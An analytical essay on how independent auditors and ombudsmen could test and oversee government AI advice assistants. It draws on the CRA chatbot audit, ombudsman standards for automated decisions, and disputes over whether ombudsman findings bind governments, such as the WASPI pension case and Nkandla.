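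The auditors also asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, six questions, two on each subject. It answered two correctly, while publicly available AI tools answered five. Charlie was rule-based at the time, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). Hogan told MPs that Charlie contained only general information about personal income tax, so it did poorly on questions about business taxes.

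Six questions were enough to reveal this gap and took almost no resources to ask, but they were far too few to estimate how often Charlie was wrong. Even if the auditors had drawn them at random from real conversations, two correct answers out of six would be consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

The choice of questions matters as well as the number. The auditors separately marked a representative sample of 153 recorded calls from real taxpayers. In those calls, employees accurately answered 50% of the general questions about individual taxes, compared with 17% in the test calls. The auditors may have asked harder questions than most callers do. An auditor can use test questions to concentrate on the answers that could do the most damage, but needs real conversations to learn what people usually ask.

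The agency's own staff marked recorded calls, and since 2019 it had reported accuracy and quality rates above 87%. Hogan's team rechecked a sample of 51 of these evaluations. The agency had rated every business tax call in the sample accurate and complete, but the auditors thought 90% were accurate and only 50% were complete. In one case the agency's evaluator had checked a single answer and passed the call, although the employee's other answers were wrong. When evaluators found an error, nobody contacted the caller to correct it.

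Hogan published the audit in October 2025, but her score for Charlie was out of date by November, when the agency switched to a generative AI version, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). The agency had told MPs that its generative chatbot would draw on more than 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000 (Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025)).

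The agency claimed that the new version was about 90% accurate in tests before release, but said it could not confirm the accuracy of live answers without reviewing every interaction. But it could estimate that accuracy from a random sample, as Hogan's team did for telephone calls. People have asked Charlie over 18 million questions since its launch. If the new version answers as many and is wrong 10% of the time, it will give about 1.8 million wrong answers.

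### Audits that check the controls

Many audits of government AI examine how an agency manages its systems but do not test the answers those systems give. For its 2026 report on the IRS, GAO reviewed the agency's AI inventory, compared its procedures with federal rules and interviewed officials. This work can help later testers, who need to know which systems exist. In November 2022, for example, the IRS began work on a tool to identify possible insider threats, but it did not add the tool to the inventory until June 2025. More than a quarter of the inventory's entries did not explain how the listed tool would benefit the agency.

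The Netherlands Court of Audit examined individual systems in more depth. In 2021 it published a list of questions for auditing algorithms, covering governance, data and models, privacy, IT controls and ethics. The following year it applied them to nine government algorithms and found that six failed at least one basic requirement. In 2024 it surveyed AI across central government and found that agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used.

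Checks like these can show that an agency does not know who may change a system or whether the system discriminates, but they are less likely to reveal that a well-documented assistant is giving people the wrong deadline.

### How to test an assistant

An audit should begin with the logs. Each entry needs to record the question, the answer, the date, the passages the assistant retrieved, and the model and configuration versions it used. Without the versions, an auditor who finds an error cannot tell whether the agency has already fixed it.

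The agency also has to keep the logs long enough for auditors to use them. The supplier of the IRS's chat system had set it to provide only 18 months of report data, so TIGTA's auditors could not see data from January 2023. The GOV.UK Chat pilot kept conversations for 12 months, but GAO's audit of AI at the IRS took almost two years, and an auditor working at that pace would have lost the pilot's earliest conversations before finishing. Conversations about tax and benefits contain sensitive information, so an agency might reasonably delete names and account numbers much sooner than the rest of the text.

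Second, auditors need a dated history of the configuration, including who approved each change and why. If wrong answers about appeals began in March, the auditor can look for a new instruction or source page that month. The current configuration alone would not show which instructions and sources the assistant was using when it misled someone.

To test functions that require a login, auditors need accounts for fictional people whose records match the test questions. They should also ask some questions through the public service, as Hogan's staff did by telephoning the same lines as everyone else, because an agency could supply a test version that works better than the real one.

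Next, people who know the law should write the questions and agree on the correct answers before seeing the assistant's replies. They should work from the legislation and court decisions and use the agency's guidance only as a secondary source. They should list what a complete answer to each question must contain, and they should mark accuracy and completeness separately, as Hogan's team did. The auditor should keep some questions secret, because an agency that has the whole set could improve only those answers.

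Assistants built on language models can answer the same question differently each time, so one run is not enough. If an assistant gets a question wrong 20% of the time, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the error, while ten runs have an 89% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.8^10). A test also needs a wide range of questions, because asking Charlie the same six questions 100 times would still have covered only six subjects.

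To compare languages, the auditor can ask the same questions in each one and look at where the results differ. Suppose an assistant answers 200 questions in English and Spanish. It gets 12 right only in English and two right only in Spanish, and the other 186 are either right in both or wrong in both. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to two would happen by chance about 1.3% of the time. The auditor can use the same method to compare formal questions with misspelt ones, or a benefits adviser's wording with a claimant's.

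The agency should tell the auditor whenever the model, the instructions or the main sources change. The auditor can then repeat the original questions to see whether any correct answers have become wrong. The auditor also needs new questions to cover new content, since a test written for 6,000 web pages would miss most of the content Canada's chatbot could use after November 2025.

### Who would do the work

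Two hundred questions in two languages, with five runs of each, produce 2,000 answers to mark. At five minutes per answer, one person would need about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. Repeating the test every quarter would take about 18 weeks a year. Software could mark the routine answers, but people would have to check a sample of its marks and any answer involving a legal dispute.

Most of that time requires knowledge of tax or benefits law, which independent offices already have. TIGTA inspectors, for instance, also judge the help IRS employees give by telephone. The inspectors listened to 200 recordings for a report published in June 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*. Offices are more likely to lack people who can extract logs, read a configuration or work out why a retrieval system returned the wrong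 page.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman is building some technical experience by using AI itself. Its first AI statement, from February 2025, listed only security monitoring and two completed pilots. By April 2026 the office was also using AI to summarise complaints so that staff could prioritise and assign them, and to fill in complaint forms from letters and emails. Some of its technical staff used AI to help write code. The statement mentions no tools for testing other agencies' systems. Running a complaint summariser teaches staff something about how such systems fail, but investigating another agency's assistant takes other skills. In its investigation of the cancelled benefits, the office relied on the consultancy Deloitte for much of the technical evidence.

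A small ombudsman's office could not keep a data scientist busy all year, so several offices might share a technical unit. Public auditors in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK have already written a joint guide to auditing machine learning. A shared unit could keep the test software and compare faults across agencies. A unit inside the government may end up testing products built by its own colleagues. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested GOV.UK Chat and belongs to the same department as GDS, which built it. A public auditor would probably be a better host, provided that ombudsmen could decide what the unit tests for them.

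Contractors can start sooner and bring skills that an office needs only occasionally. But they may want work from the agency they are testing, and they take their knowledge with them when the contract ends. An office that hires them should own the test questions, the software and the results, so that its staff can repeat the test after the next update.

Neither arrangement helps if a supplier holds the evidence and refuses to share it. An inspector general can subpoena the supplier's data, but this takes time and may not work against a company in another country. Ukraine's Diia.AI, for example, runs on a model from Google, an American company. The agency's contract could solve much of this by requiring the supplier to keep logs, announce model changes and answer auditors' questions. These terms are much easier to negotiate before signing than after something has gone wrong. Even a willing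 supplier may not have the answer. In July 2025 the IRS asked its chat supplier to find an error in how the system measured the length of chats, and they were still looking for the cause that December.

Auditors also depend on the agency's experts to explain its systems. TIGTA needed IRS officials to tell it which figures were wrong and why. The auditor should get such explanations in writing and check them. The agency's experts should not decide whether the assistant's answers are correct, because Hogan's re-marking shows how much an agency's own evaluators can miss.

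Agencies sometimes lose the staff who understand their AI systems. The IRS's AI governance team told GAO that it had lost over three-quarters of its staff, including contractors, in early 2025. The procurement office lost more than 40% of its staff in May and June that year. Officials then struggled to answer the Treasury's questions about some contracts because the people who knew the technical details had left. An independent office would benefit from collecting contracts and configuration records as an assistant is built, while the people who understand them still work at the agency.

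## Ombudsman rules for automated decisions, and who configures the assistant

An office that tests an assistant after launch finds errors that have already reached people. Ombudsmen have also tried to prevent errors by telling agencies what to do before they automate. Their guidance mostly covers decisions, such as whether to stop a benefit, but parts of it could become instructions for an assistant.

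### What ombudsmen tell agencies to do

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) is the latest edition of a guide that Australian agencies first published in 2007. The office updated it with the federal privacy regulator and the Attorney-General's Department. The guide covers software that makes decisions or only helps with them, including software that gives people a preliminary assessment. It seems to cover an assistant that tells a claimant she probably qualifies for a benefit.

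Under the guide, an agency should first identify the law that allows it to automate the decision. It should then turn the legislation into written rules for the software, note beside each rule the section of the Act it comes from, and retest the system after every change. If the rule for cancelling Australian unemployment payments had carried such a note, someone would have had a reason to reread the rule when Parliament changed "must" to "may".

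The agency should also give people reasons for a decision, tell them how to challenge it, and offer telephone help to those who struggle online. Before launch, it should plan how to correct a mistake that affects many people. But the guide's checklist is not mandatory.

The NSW Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government* (2021) grew out of complaints about Revenue NSW, the state's debt collector, which was taking unpaid fines directly from people's bank accounts. Some people had no money left for rent or food. They didn't know software was involved, and the Ombudsman found out only while looking into their complaints.

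The NSW Ombudsman's office suggested that Revenue NSW get expert legal advice on the system. Eleven months later the agency had not done so, because it thought it had already fixed any legal problems. The Ombudsman then got advice from a senior barrister, who confirmed the office's doubts. The Ombudsman concluded that an agency cannot fully automate a power that the law leaves to an official's discretion. He also listed questions for Parliament to ask before it authorises a system, such as whether people can opt out and whether those harmed by an error can get compensation.

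In Canada, *Getting Ahead of the Curve* (2021), a joint report by British Columbia's ombudsperson and privacy commissioner and their counterpart in Yukon, proposed a larger role for the oversight offices. Agencies would have to send them an assessment of the fairness and privacy risks of every existing or planned AI programme. Suppliers that wanted to keep a high-risk system secret would still have to let the offices inspect it in private. Two years later Jay Chalke, British Columbia's ombudsperson, argued that regulators should also audit systems after launch. His *Implications and Challenges of AI for Parliamentary Ombuds Work in Canada* pointed out that an ombudsman who cannot see a system's code or inputs can judge only its outputs.

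The Dutch Ombudsman published his standards in March 2021, less than seven weeks after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the government. The Nationale ombudsman's *Een burger is geen dataset* (2021) ("A citizen is not a dataset") tells agencies to be clear, accessible and focused on solutions. It also says they should always offer personal contact and build in a "stop button" that lets an official or a citizen have a case taken out of the system and considered separately.

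The report describes a woman who kept getting fines for cars that weren't hers. The real owner had registered them under false details. When the authorities couldn't trace the owner, an algorithm looked for someone else with a matching name and date of birth, and it kept finding her. Officials checked by hand several times and held back a fine, but nobody dealt with the cause. A stop button would have let her case leave the system after her first complaint.

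In November 2024, France's Défenseur des droits, both an ombudsman and an equality body, reported on algorithms in public services. The office focused on human involvement and explanations, and was concerned that an official who is supposed to make the decision may in practice just approve the computer's result.

These offices broadly agree that an agency needs legal authority to automate decisions, and that people should get reasons they can understand and be able to reach a person. The Australian, Canadian and Dutch documents also call for continued checks after launch, and the Australian ones are especially detailed about records.

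Ombudsmen disagree about how much an agency may automate. The Nationale ombudsman wants algorithms to support officials, not replace them, while the Australian guidance allows fully automated decisions where the law leaves nothing to an official's judgement. Only the Canadian report recommends requiring agencies to submit every AI programme to an outside office for review.

### How a Finnish finding led to legislation

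Most of this guidance is not binding, but in Finland an ombudsman's criticism helped change the law. Taxpayers had complained about mistakes in automated tax assessments. The tax administration corrected those mistakes, but Maija Sakslin, the deputy parliamentary ombudsman, then examined the automated procedure.

The administration told Sakslin that it settled hundreds of thousands of matters a year without an official handling them. It argued that officials were still responsible because they had written the rules the software followed. In November 2019 she decided that this was not enough. Finland's constitution requires a basis in law for any use of public power and makes officials answerable for what they do. Tax law did not regulate automated decisions precisely enough or establish which official would answer for a wrong one.

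Finland's parliament then passed general rules on automated decisions, which took effect on 1 May 2023. An agency can automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgement or an official has already made that judgement. People have to write the decision rules in advance, which excludes software that learns its own rules. The agency must tell the person affected that the decision was automated, and someone who disagrees can generally ask an official to review it free of charge.

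The reform covers advice as well as decisions. An agency that answers questions through a chatbot has to tell users they are dealing with a machine and give them a way to reach a person.

Sakslin was only partly responsible for the reform. Parliament's constitutional law committee had raised similar concerns about automated decisions in other fields, so the government was under pressure from both. The reform took about three and a half years, and her decision could not itself stop the software. But unlike the Australian Ombudsman in the Robodebt case, she asked whether the law allowed the system at all, even though the agency had already corrected the complainants' assessments.

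Guidance can also enter the law less visibly. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) refers Australian officials who instruct the drafters of federal bills to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide. In New South Wales, Revenue NSW began leaving a minimum sum in people's accounts while the Ombudsman was looking into the complaints, and legislation later made this protection permanent.

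### Six rules for a benefits assistant

A standard such as "be accessible" is too vague to put into an assistant's configuration. The assistant needs instructions that apply to a particular conversation, and an auditor needs to be able to check whether it followed them. For a benefits assistant, they might read:

1. When a user mentions a refusal or a stopped payment, state the right to appeal, the deadline and how to appeal, even if the user has not asked.
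2. Explain the conditions for a benefit and anything the user could lose by claiming it, but never discourage a claim or an appeal.
3. Say when the law is uncertain or leaves the decision to an official. Do not present the agency's view as the only possible one.
4. Connect the user to a person on request, and pass on the conversation so that the user need not repeat it.
5. If a deadline is unclear, tell the user to act by the earliest date that could apply.
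6. Link to the law or official guidance behind each answer. If the user thinks an answer is wrong, explain how to complain to the agency and to the ombudsman.

Several of these rules adapt the published standards. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants the reasons for a decision to include how to challenge it, and the Dutch standards require personal contact. The rule against discouraging claims is based more on the childcare benefits scandal, in which the benefits office deliberately did not tell parents they could reapply.

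Suppose a man writes, "Your letter of 3 March stopped my housing benefit because I missed an appointment, but I was in hospital. Is it worth appealing?" In this invented benefit system, the agency can stop payments if someone misses an appointment without a good reason, and claimants have 30 days to appeal.

If the agency has told the assistant not to give advice, it might reply that it can't comment on individual cases, that benefits may stop after a missed appointment, and that a linked page explains how appointments work. All of this is true, but the man could read it, conclude that the decision was correct and miss the deadline. With the six rules, the reply might be:

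> You can appeal for free. You have 30 days, but it's unclear from the guidance whether they start on the date of the letter or the day you received it, so it's safest to send your appeal by 2 April. The agency should stop your benefit only if you had no good reason for missing the appointment. An official decides what counts as a good reason, so I can't tell you whether you would win, but a hospital letter with the dates of your stay would be useful evidence. The appeal form and the regulation are linked below. I can also connect you to a member of staff.

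This reply still doesn't tell him whether an appeal is worthwhile or predict the result, but it gives him what he needs to decide. An auditor could test the first rule by describing refusals in many ways and checking that each reply includes the right to appeal, the deadline and the method. The test should include messages that never use the word "refusal", such as "they've cut me off". Language models sometimes fail to follow instructions, so having the rule in the configuration does not prove that the assistant follows it.

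The rules could also do harm if the agency applied them crudely, because a claim can leave the claimant worse off. In Britain, for example, claiming Universal Credit could permanently end someone's older tax credits, even if they then received less money. An assistant that always encouraged people to claim would have served them badly, so the second rule includes what they could lose.

Handing users over to a person also costs money. If an assistant has 10,000 conversations a day and 5% of users ask for a person, staff have to take 500 calls a day. At 12 minutes each, those calls take 100 hours, enough to occupy 20 employees for five hours each. If an agency adopts the rule without hiring or reassigning anyone, users who ask for a person will end up waiting in a queue.

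### Four ways for an office to take part

An agency that adopted these rules voluntarily could quietly drop them. An independent office could help keep them in place by publishing standards, commenting on drafts, vetoing changes or writing part of the assistant's configuration.

All four raise the problem that auditors call self-review. People who judge their own work tend to overlook its faults or excuse them. If an ombudsman helped to write an instruction that misled a claimant, the claimant could reasonably doubt that the same office would investigate her complaint fairly. The agency could also defend itself by saying that the ombudsman had approved the wording.

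Publishing standards creates the least difficulty, and ombudsmen already do it. The Nationale ombudsman says he will use his standards to judge agencies. The NSW Ombudsman's web page *Automated decision making systems* shows that the office both advises agencies on these systems and investigates complaints about them. This is similar to a court applying a principle from one of its earlier judgments. The office judges how the agency applied a general rule, and it did not design the system in dispute.

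An office may still be slow to see a fault that its own standards overlooked, and an investigator with a checklist may pass an assistant that satisfies every item but misleads people. The bigger weakness is that agencies can ignore standards. Revenue NSW did not follow even a specific suggestion to get legal advice.

Consultation would let an office comment on an actual assistant before launch. The Commonwealth Ombudsman encourages agencies to test their systems with oversight bodies, which might check how the rules handle disputed points of law or try difficult cases in a test version. The office could notice, for instance, that an assistant never mentions appeals. But an agency might show the office a few screens and later claim that the office had approved the whole system.

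The office can limit this danger by commenting in writing, listing what it did and did not examine, and publishing the comments at launch. It can also use different staff for advice and investigations. British Columbia's ombudsperson has a consultation and training team for public authorities, but the team's work is not completely separate from investigations. Macmillan, who managed investigations, and Byrne, who belonged to the consultation team, together presented the office's views on AI to local governments in *Fair AI Finding Balance* (2023). That seems harmless for a general talk, but it would be riskier if both had worked on an assistant that the office later investigated.

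Some ombudsman offices are careful about answering questions in advance, with good reason, because they may later have to rule on a complaint. Bocacao asked the office of New Zealand's Ombudsman how official information law applies to AI, and published the correspondence in *AI systems and OIA section 22 and 23*. Staff met him and discussed how far the Ombudsman could address his questions before the office sent a reply for publication.

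A veto would give the office real power but also make it partly responsible for every change it allowed. An agency may update its sources every day, and no ombudsman could properly check each revision. If the agency could go ahead after a week without an objection, people would treat the office's silence as approval. If the agency always had to wait for approval, the veto could delay correcting a dangerous error.

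A narrower veto could work. It might cover only changes to what the assistant tells people about appeals, complaints and reaching a person. The agency could correct an urgent error and explain itself afterwards. Even so, the office would spend much of its time reacting to the agency's wording, and users would struggle to tell who had decided what.

Letting the office write its own section of the instructions may be easier to manage than giving it a veto, even though it looks like the most direct conflict of interest. The office would write a short passage, such as the six rules, that the agency could not edit. Everyone could read the passage and know who was responsible for it. The agency would remain responsible for the rest of the configuration, which the office could investigate without judging its own work. Model developers already impose some rules to protect users that agencies cannot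 override, so protected instructions would not be new.

Under this arrangement, the agency could still weaken the office's rules without editing them, for example by adding a later instruction to keep every answer under 40 words, or by removing the appeals page from the assistant's sources. The office's rules would therefore have to take priority over conflicting instructions, and the office would need to see the full configuration and test the assistant's answers. Not every office could take on this role. US inspectors general, for example, are not allowed to run an agency's programmes.

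The office still should not judge the passage it wrote. If its rule about deadlines misleads someone, a public auditor or an ombudsman from another jurisdiction could investigate whether the rule was at fault, with the same access to the conversation logs. The office should also have to correct its wording quickly and publish the reasons, as it would expect an agency to do.

The objection also has to be weighed against the alternative, in which the agency alone decides what the assistant says about challenging the agency's decisions. An ombudsman's mistake in six published rules would be easier to find and correct than an omission in instructions that nobody outside the agency has read. The best combination is probably published standards and a short protected passage, with another body handling complaints about that passage. A general veto would compromise the office's independence more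 and would probably protect users less.

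## Recommendations or binding orders

An ombudsman who wrote part of an assistant's instructions would be telling the agency what to do. Most ombudsmen don't have that power. An agency can normally refuse their recommendations, and many ombudsmen defend this limit on their power.

### Why many ombudsmen prefer to recommend

An agency that faces no penalty has less reason to call in its lawyers and more reason to hand over the file and admit a mistake. The complainant doesn't need a lawyer and doesn't risk paying the other side's costs. An ombudsman can also criticise conduct that was lawful but shabby, such as a confusing letter, which a court usually couldn't address. If findings were enforceable, agencies could fairly demand hearings, rules of evidence and an appeal, and parliaments would probably narrow the range of complaints the office could take. There is also a democratic argument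 for leaving spending decisions to ministers, since some remedies cost billions and voters can remove ministers but not an ombudsman.

There is some evidence that this approach works. Hertogh (2001), in *Coercion, Cooperation, and Control*, compared Dutch administrative courts, which can compel agencies, with the National Ombudsman, who relies on cooperation. He concluded that the Ombudsman tended to change agencies' policies more. An agency that loses in court may do the minimum for the person who brought the case, while officials who have talked a problem through are more likely to change how they work. Ten Berge and Langbroek (2005), in *The surplus value of the ombudsman*, also argued that Dutch ombudsmen do more than supplement the courts and give citizens a distinct kind of protection.

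Both studies predate the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority largely disregarded the Ombudsman's 2017 report. Cooperation may well work better in ordinary cases but still fail when an agency is determined to resist.

Ombudsmen often point to their compliance rates, such as the Australian Ombudsman's 91%. According to Beyond The Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary papers, Karl Banister of Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) described compliance as "exceptionally high" in a letter to MPs and credited his office's careful investigations.

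These rates are less informative than they seem. An agency can accept a recommendation and never carry it out, and an ombudsman can raise the rate by asking for less. The rate also counts every recommendation equally. If an agency accepts 99 recommendations that would each help one person and refuses one that would help 10,000, its compliance rate is 99%, but the accepted recommendations cover only about 1% of the people who would have been helped.

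### Why others want orders

When an agency can refuse a recommendation, it makes the final decision on a complaint against itself. *Yet another stinging betrayal for the Waspi women*, an editorial in The Independent, objected that the minister who had rejected the PHSO's conclusions was not an independent adjudicator. Refusal also delays a remedy while people continue to suffer. Robodebt continued for two and a half years after the Australian Ombudsman's first report.

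The power to give orders can help even if an office rarely uses it. IRS officials who receive a request from the US taxpayer advocate's office know that an order may follow, which probably makes them more willing to negotiate.

An ombudsman with binding powers can still work informally. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service handles complaints against banks and insurers without charge and mostly on paper, and its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. But it deals with private firms and its awards are capped, so it never has to decide whether a government should pay several billion pounds.

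Agencies' refusals to follow recommendations lead to lawsuits, just as supporters of recommendations worry that binding orders would. An agency that objects to an order must pay to challenge it in court, but if it rejects a recommendation, the complainants must pay to sue.

### When a British minister may reject a finding

In the leading British case, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used leaflets between 1996 and 2004 to encourage people to stay in company pension schemes, without warning them that they could lose their pensions if a scheme closed without enough money. The Parliamentary Ombudsman reported in March 2006 that this was maladministration and had caused injustice. Landmark Chambers' *R (Bradley and others) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* recounts that the minister rejected the findings and a group of pensioners took him to court.

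In 2007, the High Court held in *Bradley and Others v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* that the Ombudsman's findings of fact bound the minister unless he could show that they were flawed or irrational. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2008. According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 13 notes on key cases*, it held that a minister can lawfully reject even a rational finding, and that he must answer to Parliament rather than to judges if he refuses a remedy.

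But the Court of Appeal required ministers to have "cogent reasons" for rejecting a finding. It isn't enough that a reasonable person could have reached the opposite view. This minister's reasons for rejecting the finding about the leaflets failed that test.

A year later, in *Equitable Members Action Group v Her Majesty's Treasury*, the High Court applied the test to Equitable Life, an insurer that had come close to collapse. The court said that the test directly covers findings of maladministration and injustice but not a recommendation to pay compensation. A minister therefore needs better reasons to deny that a mistake harmed people than to refuse compensation. If a British agency admitted that its assistant had given out a wrong deadline but refused to compensate anyone, the courts would be reluctant to intervene.

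### Women's state pension age

The limits of the British test are clearest in a dispute that is still before the courts. Women born in the 1950s expected a state pension at 60, but a 1995 Act raised the age. In 2018 the PHSO began investigating complaints that the DWP had not properly informed them of the change. The PHSO found that poor decisions between 2005 and 2007 had delayed letters to the women by 28 months. In its final report of March 2024, it found that the delay had deprived the complainants of chances to make informed decisions and of some of their sense of control over their lives, but it found no direct financial loss. It recommended a remedy for the women who had suffered injustice and placed the six whose cases it had studied in its £1,000 to £2,950 compensation band.

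The government refused in December 2024, and the campaign group Women Against State Pension Inequality (WASPI) sued. The case revealed that officials' advice to ministers had left out a 2007 evaluation showing how many people read unsolicited pension letters. The two sides settled days before the hearing, and the DWP agreed to make a new decision within 12 weeks, according to IBTimes UK's *WASPI Campaign Secures DWP Reconsideration Deal*.

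On 29 January 2026 the government refused again, citing the rediscovered evaluation in support. *Government's new decision* (UK Government, 2026) accepts and apologises for the delay but disputes that most of the affected women suffered an injustice. In the evaluation, 59% of women in their 50s and 30% of people in their 40s had read at least some of an earlier pension mailing. The government used the midpoint, about 45%, as a rough guide to how many of the affected women would have read a letter. It added that people who knew little about pensions were the least likely to read one, and that most of the women already knew their pension age was rising.

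This is a fair argument against paying every woman the same amount, but a weaker one for paying none of them. The Independent's editorial put the number of women as high as 3.8 million, and 45% of that is about 1.7 million possible readers, though many of them would have known already. The government answers that nobody can now establish what each woman knew 20 years ago. It costed a flat-rate scheme at up to £10.3 billion, according to The Independent's *Waspi women denied compensation for second time*. That is roughly enough to pay 3.5 million women the top award.

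Women Against State Pension Inequality (WASPI) has sued again. In its fundraising appeal, *The DWP is still defying the Ombudsman* (2026), the group argues that the government ignored the loss of autonomy and confused knowing that the pension age was rising with knowing that one's own had risen. The PHSO has made submissions defending its report. In mid-August the claim was still waiting for a judge's permission to proceed. On 20 October the minister, Torsten Bell, estimated the government's legal costs at about £120,000 plus VAT, depending on how the litigation went, as recorded in UK Parliament's *Women against State Pension Inequality* (2026).

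Even if WASPI won, the government would only have to decide a third time, because the court cannot order it to pay. WASPI's previous case cost the group £364,506, of which it recovered £180,000. A person misled by a chatbot could hardly raise that much.

The argument over money also held up the DWP's plan to improve its communications, which should have been uncontroversial. The department had stopped work on the plan by January 2026, and Paula Sussex, the Ombudsman, told MPs she was "very concerned", according to Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026). The new decision included a promise to publish a plan after all.

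A similar dispute about an AI assistant would start from better evidence if the agency had kept the assistant's logs. The logs would show who asked about a deadline and what the assistant replied, so nobody would have to estimate how many people read a letter. The agency could still argue that a user already knew the right date or would never have appealed.

### South Africa's binding remedies

South Africa's constitution gives its ombudsman, the Public Protector, the power to "take appropriate remedial action". In March 2014 the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, reported that President Jacob Zuma had benefited improperly from state-funded building work at Nkandla, his private home. She told him to repay part of the cost of features unrelated to security. He did not pay, and the National Assembly, where his party had a majority, cleared him.

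Two opposition parties went to the Constitutional Court, which ruled unanimously against both the president and the Assembly. Chief Justice Mogoeng (2016) held in *Economic Freedom Fighters v Speaker of the National Assembly and Others* that the Public Protector's remedies bind the people they are addressed to unless a court sets them aside. The president could challenge the report in court, but he could not set it aside himself just because another inquiry had suited him better. In *Law Society applauds landmark judgment*, the Law Society of South Africa welcomed the ruling as confirmation that such remedies are binding.

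Zuma repaid about 7.8 million rand in September 2016, two and a half years after the report. The remedy was binding, but repayment was slow because it took a lawsuit to establish that. The opposition parties sued again over the Assembly's failure to hold him to account, and won in December 2017. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Constitutional Court on judgement on Economic Freedom Fighters v Speaker* links that second case to his delay in carrying out the remedy.

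The ruling also made the Public Protector's mistakes more consequential. In 2017 Madonsela's successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, ordered a parliamentary committee to start amending the constitution to change the central bank's mandate. British ministers could have declined such a proposal by letter, but South Africa's central bank had to go to the High Court, which struck the order down within two months.

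### Between advice and orders

Several legal systems have options between recommendations and binding orders. The mildest requires an agency to comply or explain itself by a deadline. The European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, can require a detailed reply within three months. A US Taxpayer Advocate Directive works similarly but involves more steps. A deadline stops an agency from ignoring a finding, but the agency can meet it with a poor explanation.

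If a British public body has not put an injustice right, the PHSO can next involve parliament by laying a special report before both Houses. Someone has to judge whether the body has really complied, and a court ruling of 6 March 2026, which Beyond The Vote quotes, supports a demanding standard. The PHSO had asked the Charity Commission to review how it handled safeguarding risks. The judge said the PHSO plainly wanted either an explanation of how the commission had assessed those risks properly or an admission that it had not.

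Parliament is a weak enforcer when the government has a majority. In January 2025, 105 of the 650 MPs voted in support of the pension findings, but this did not change the decision. When an MP later asked the DWP to allow a vote on compensation, the reply in Parallel Parliament's *State Retirement Pensions* (2026) only restated that the government had decided. Sussex wrote to MPs in February 2026 that her office could not compel the government and that it was for Parliament to judge whether ministers had done enough, according to Beyond The Vote's *Letter from Paula Sussex, Ombudsman and Chair, Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026). The following month, one MP raised enforceable mechanisms with her at a committee hearing.

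Courts can also enforce an ombudsman's findings. In Northern Ireland, a person can in some cases ask a county court for compensation if the ombudsman finds that they suffered from a public body's maladministration. In New Zealand, an ombudsman's recommendation to release official information becomes a legal duty after 20 working days unless the cabinet formally vetoes it. The government can still refuse, but it has to do so publicly.

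### A ladder of interventions for an assistant

Most of the argument so far concerns compensation for past mistakes. An AI assistant can also still be repeating an error to people, and an office could stop the error through milder or more drastic measures.

| Intervention | Speed needed | Cost if the office is wrong | Power that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one person's outcome | Before that person's deadline or next payment | The agency reopens a case or pays money it did not owe | Binding order within the agency's existing legal powers |
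| Attach a warning to an answer | Same day | Some users doubt a correct answer | Binding at once, with objections afterwards |
| Send a topic to staff | Within a day | Longer queues, and no answer for people who cannot wait or phone | Binding for a few days, then independent review |
| Restore an earlier configuration | A day or two, after testing | Old errors return | Comply or explain within 48 hours |
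| Suspend the assistant | Within hours, for widespread or dangerous faults | Everyone loses the service | Binding for a day or two, and longer only if a court or regulator agrees |

The easiest way to deal with a doubtful answer about a deadline is to add a warning that the deadline is in dispute. But if an office attached warnings to dozens of answers, people would soon stop reading the warnings.

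Restoring an earlier configuration can do damage, even if the agency has used it before. The earlier version may contain outdated benefit rates or lack a security fix, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model it ran on. The agency's engineers are better placed than an ombudsman to know this, so it makes sense to let them choose another way of correcting the fault, provided that they explain the choice in writing and the ombudsman's office can test the result.

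Sending one topic to staff costs far less than suspending the assistant. Suppose a benefits assistant has 10,000 conversations a day, and 200 users ask about appeal deadlines. If the answer is wrong, one in ten of those users misses an appeal worth £5,000, an average loss of £500 per user who asks. Anyone who has to phone instead loses £20 worth of time.

Sending the topic to staff costs the 200 users £4,000 a day in total. If the answer is wrong, it saves them £100,000. The office should therefore step in if it thinks the chance that the answer is wrong is more than 4% (£4,000 ÷ £100,000). Suspending the assistant costs all 10,000 users £200,000 a day in total, so it would do more harm than good even if the office were certain the answer was wrong. On these figures, suspension is worthwhile only if more than 400 people a day are getting an answer that harmful.

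The £20 average obscures large differences between users. A deaf user or someone working night shifts may have no practical way to phone, so the assistant may be the only part of the service they can use. An office that orders referrals to a phone line without checking whether anyone will answer could leave people worse off than if the assistant had given them a wrong answer with a warning.

Suspension is still needed when a system has to stop within hours, such as an assistant that reveals other people's records or an agent that starts taking payments from the wrong accounts. In the EU, market surveillance authorities can order some AI systems withdrawn, but an ombudsman is likely to hear about the first victims sooner.

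### A short suspension with quick review

An office could have the power to pause one answer, or one kind of action, for seven days. The pause would take effect at once, and the office would publish its reasons the same day. The agency could end it early by correcting the answer and letting the office test the new one. If the agency disagreed, a judge or tribunal member would decide within the seven days whether there was a serious chance the answer was wrong and whether the pause was doing more harm than it prevented. Without a ruling in the office's favour, the pause would lapse, and the office could not impose it again on the same grounds.

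In the example, a mistaken pause would send 1,400 people to staff. A disputed US directive can last 270 days. If the office was right and the agency took that long to give way, 54,000 people would have asked about the deadline in that time. The office could be wrong quite often and still do more good than harm.

A week's pause meets most of the objections to binding orders. It costs little public money and creates no new right to compensation, and the agency would seldom go through a long court case to avoid it. The rest of the ombudsman's work stays informal, so staff could still settle ordinary complaints by telephone. The pause is still likely to damage cooperation somewhat. An agency that expects one may become slower to share draft configurations or early doubts, and lawyers for people who had already received the answer would certainly quote the ruling.

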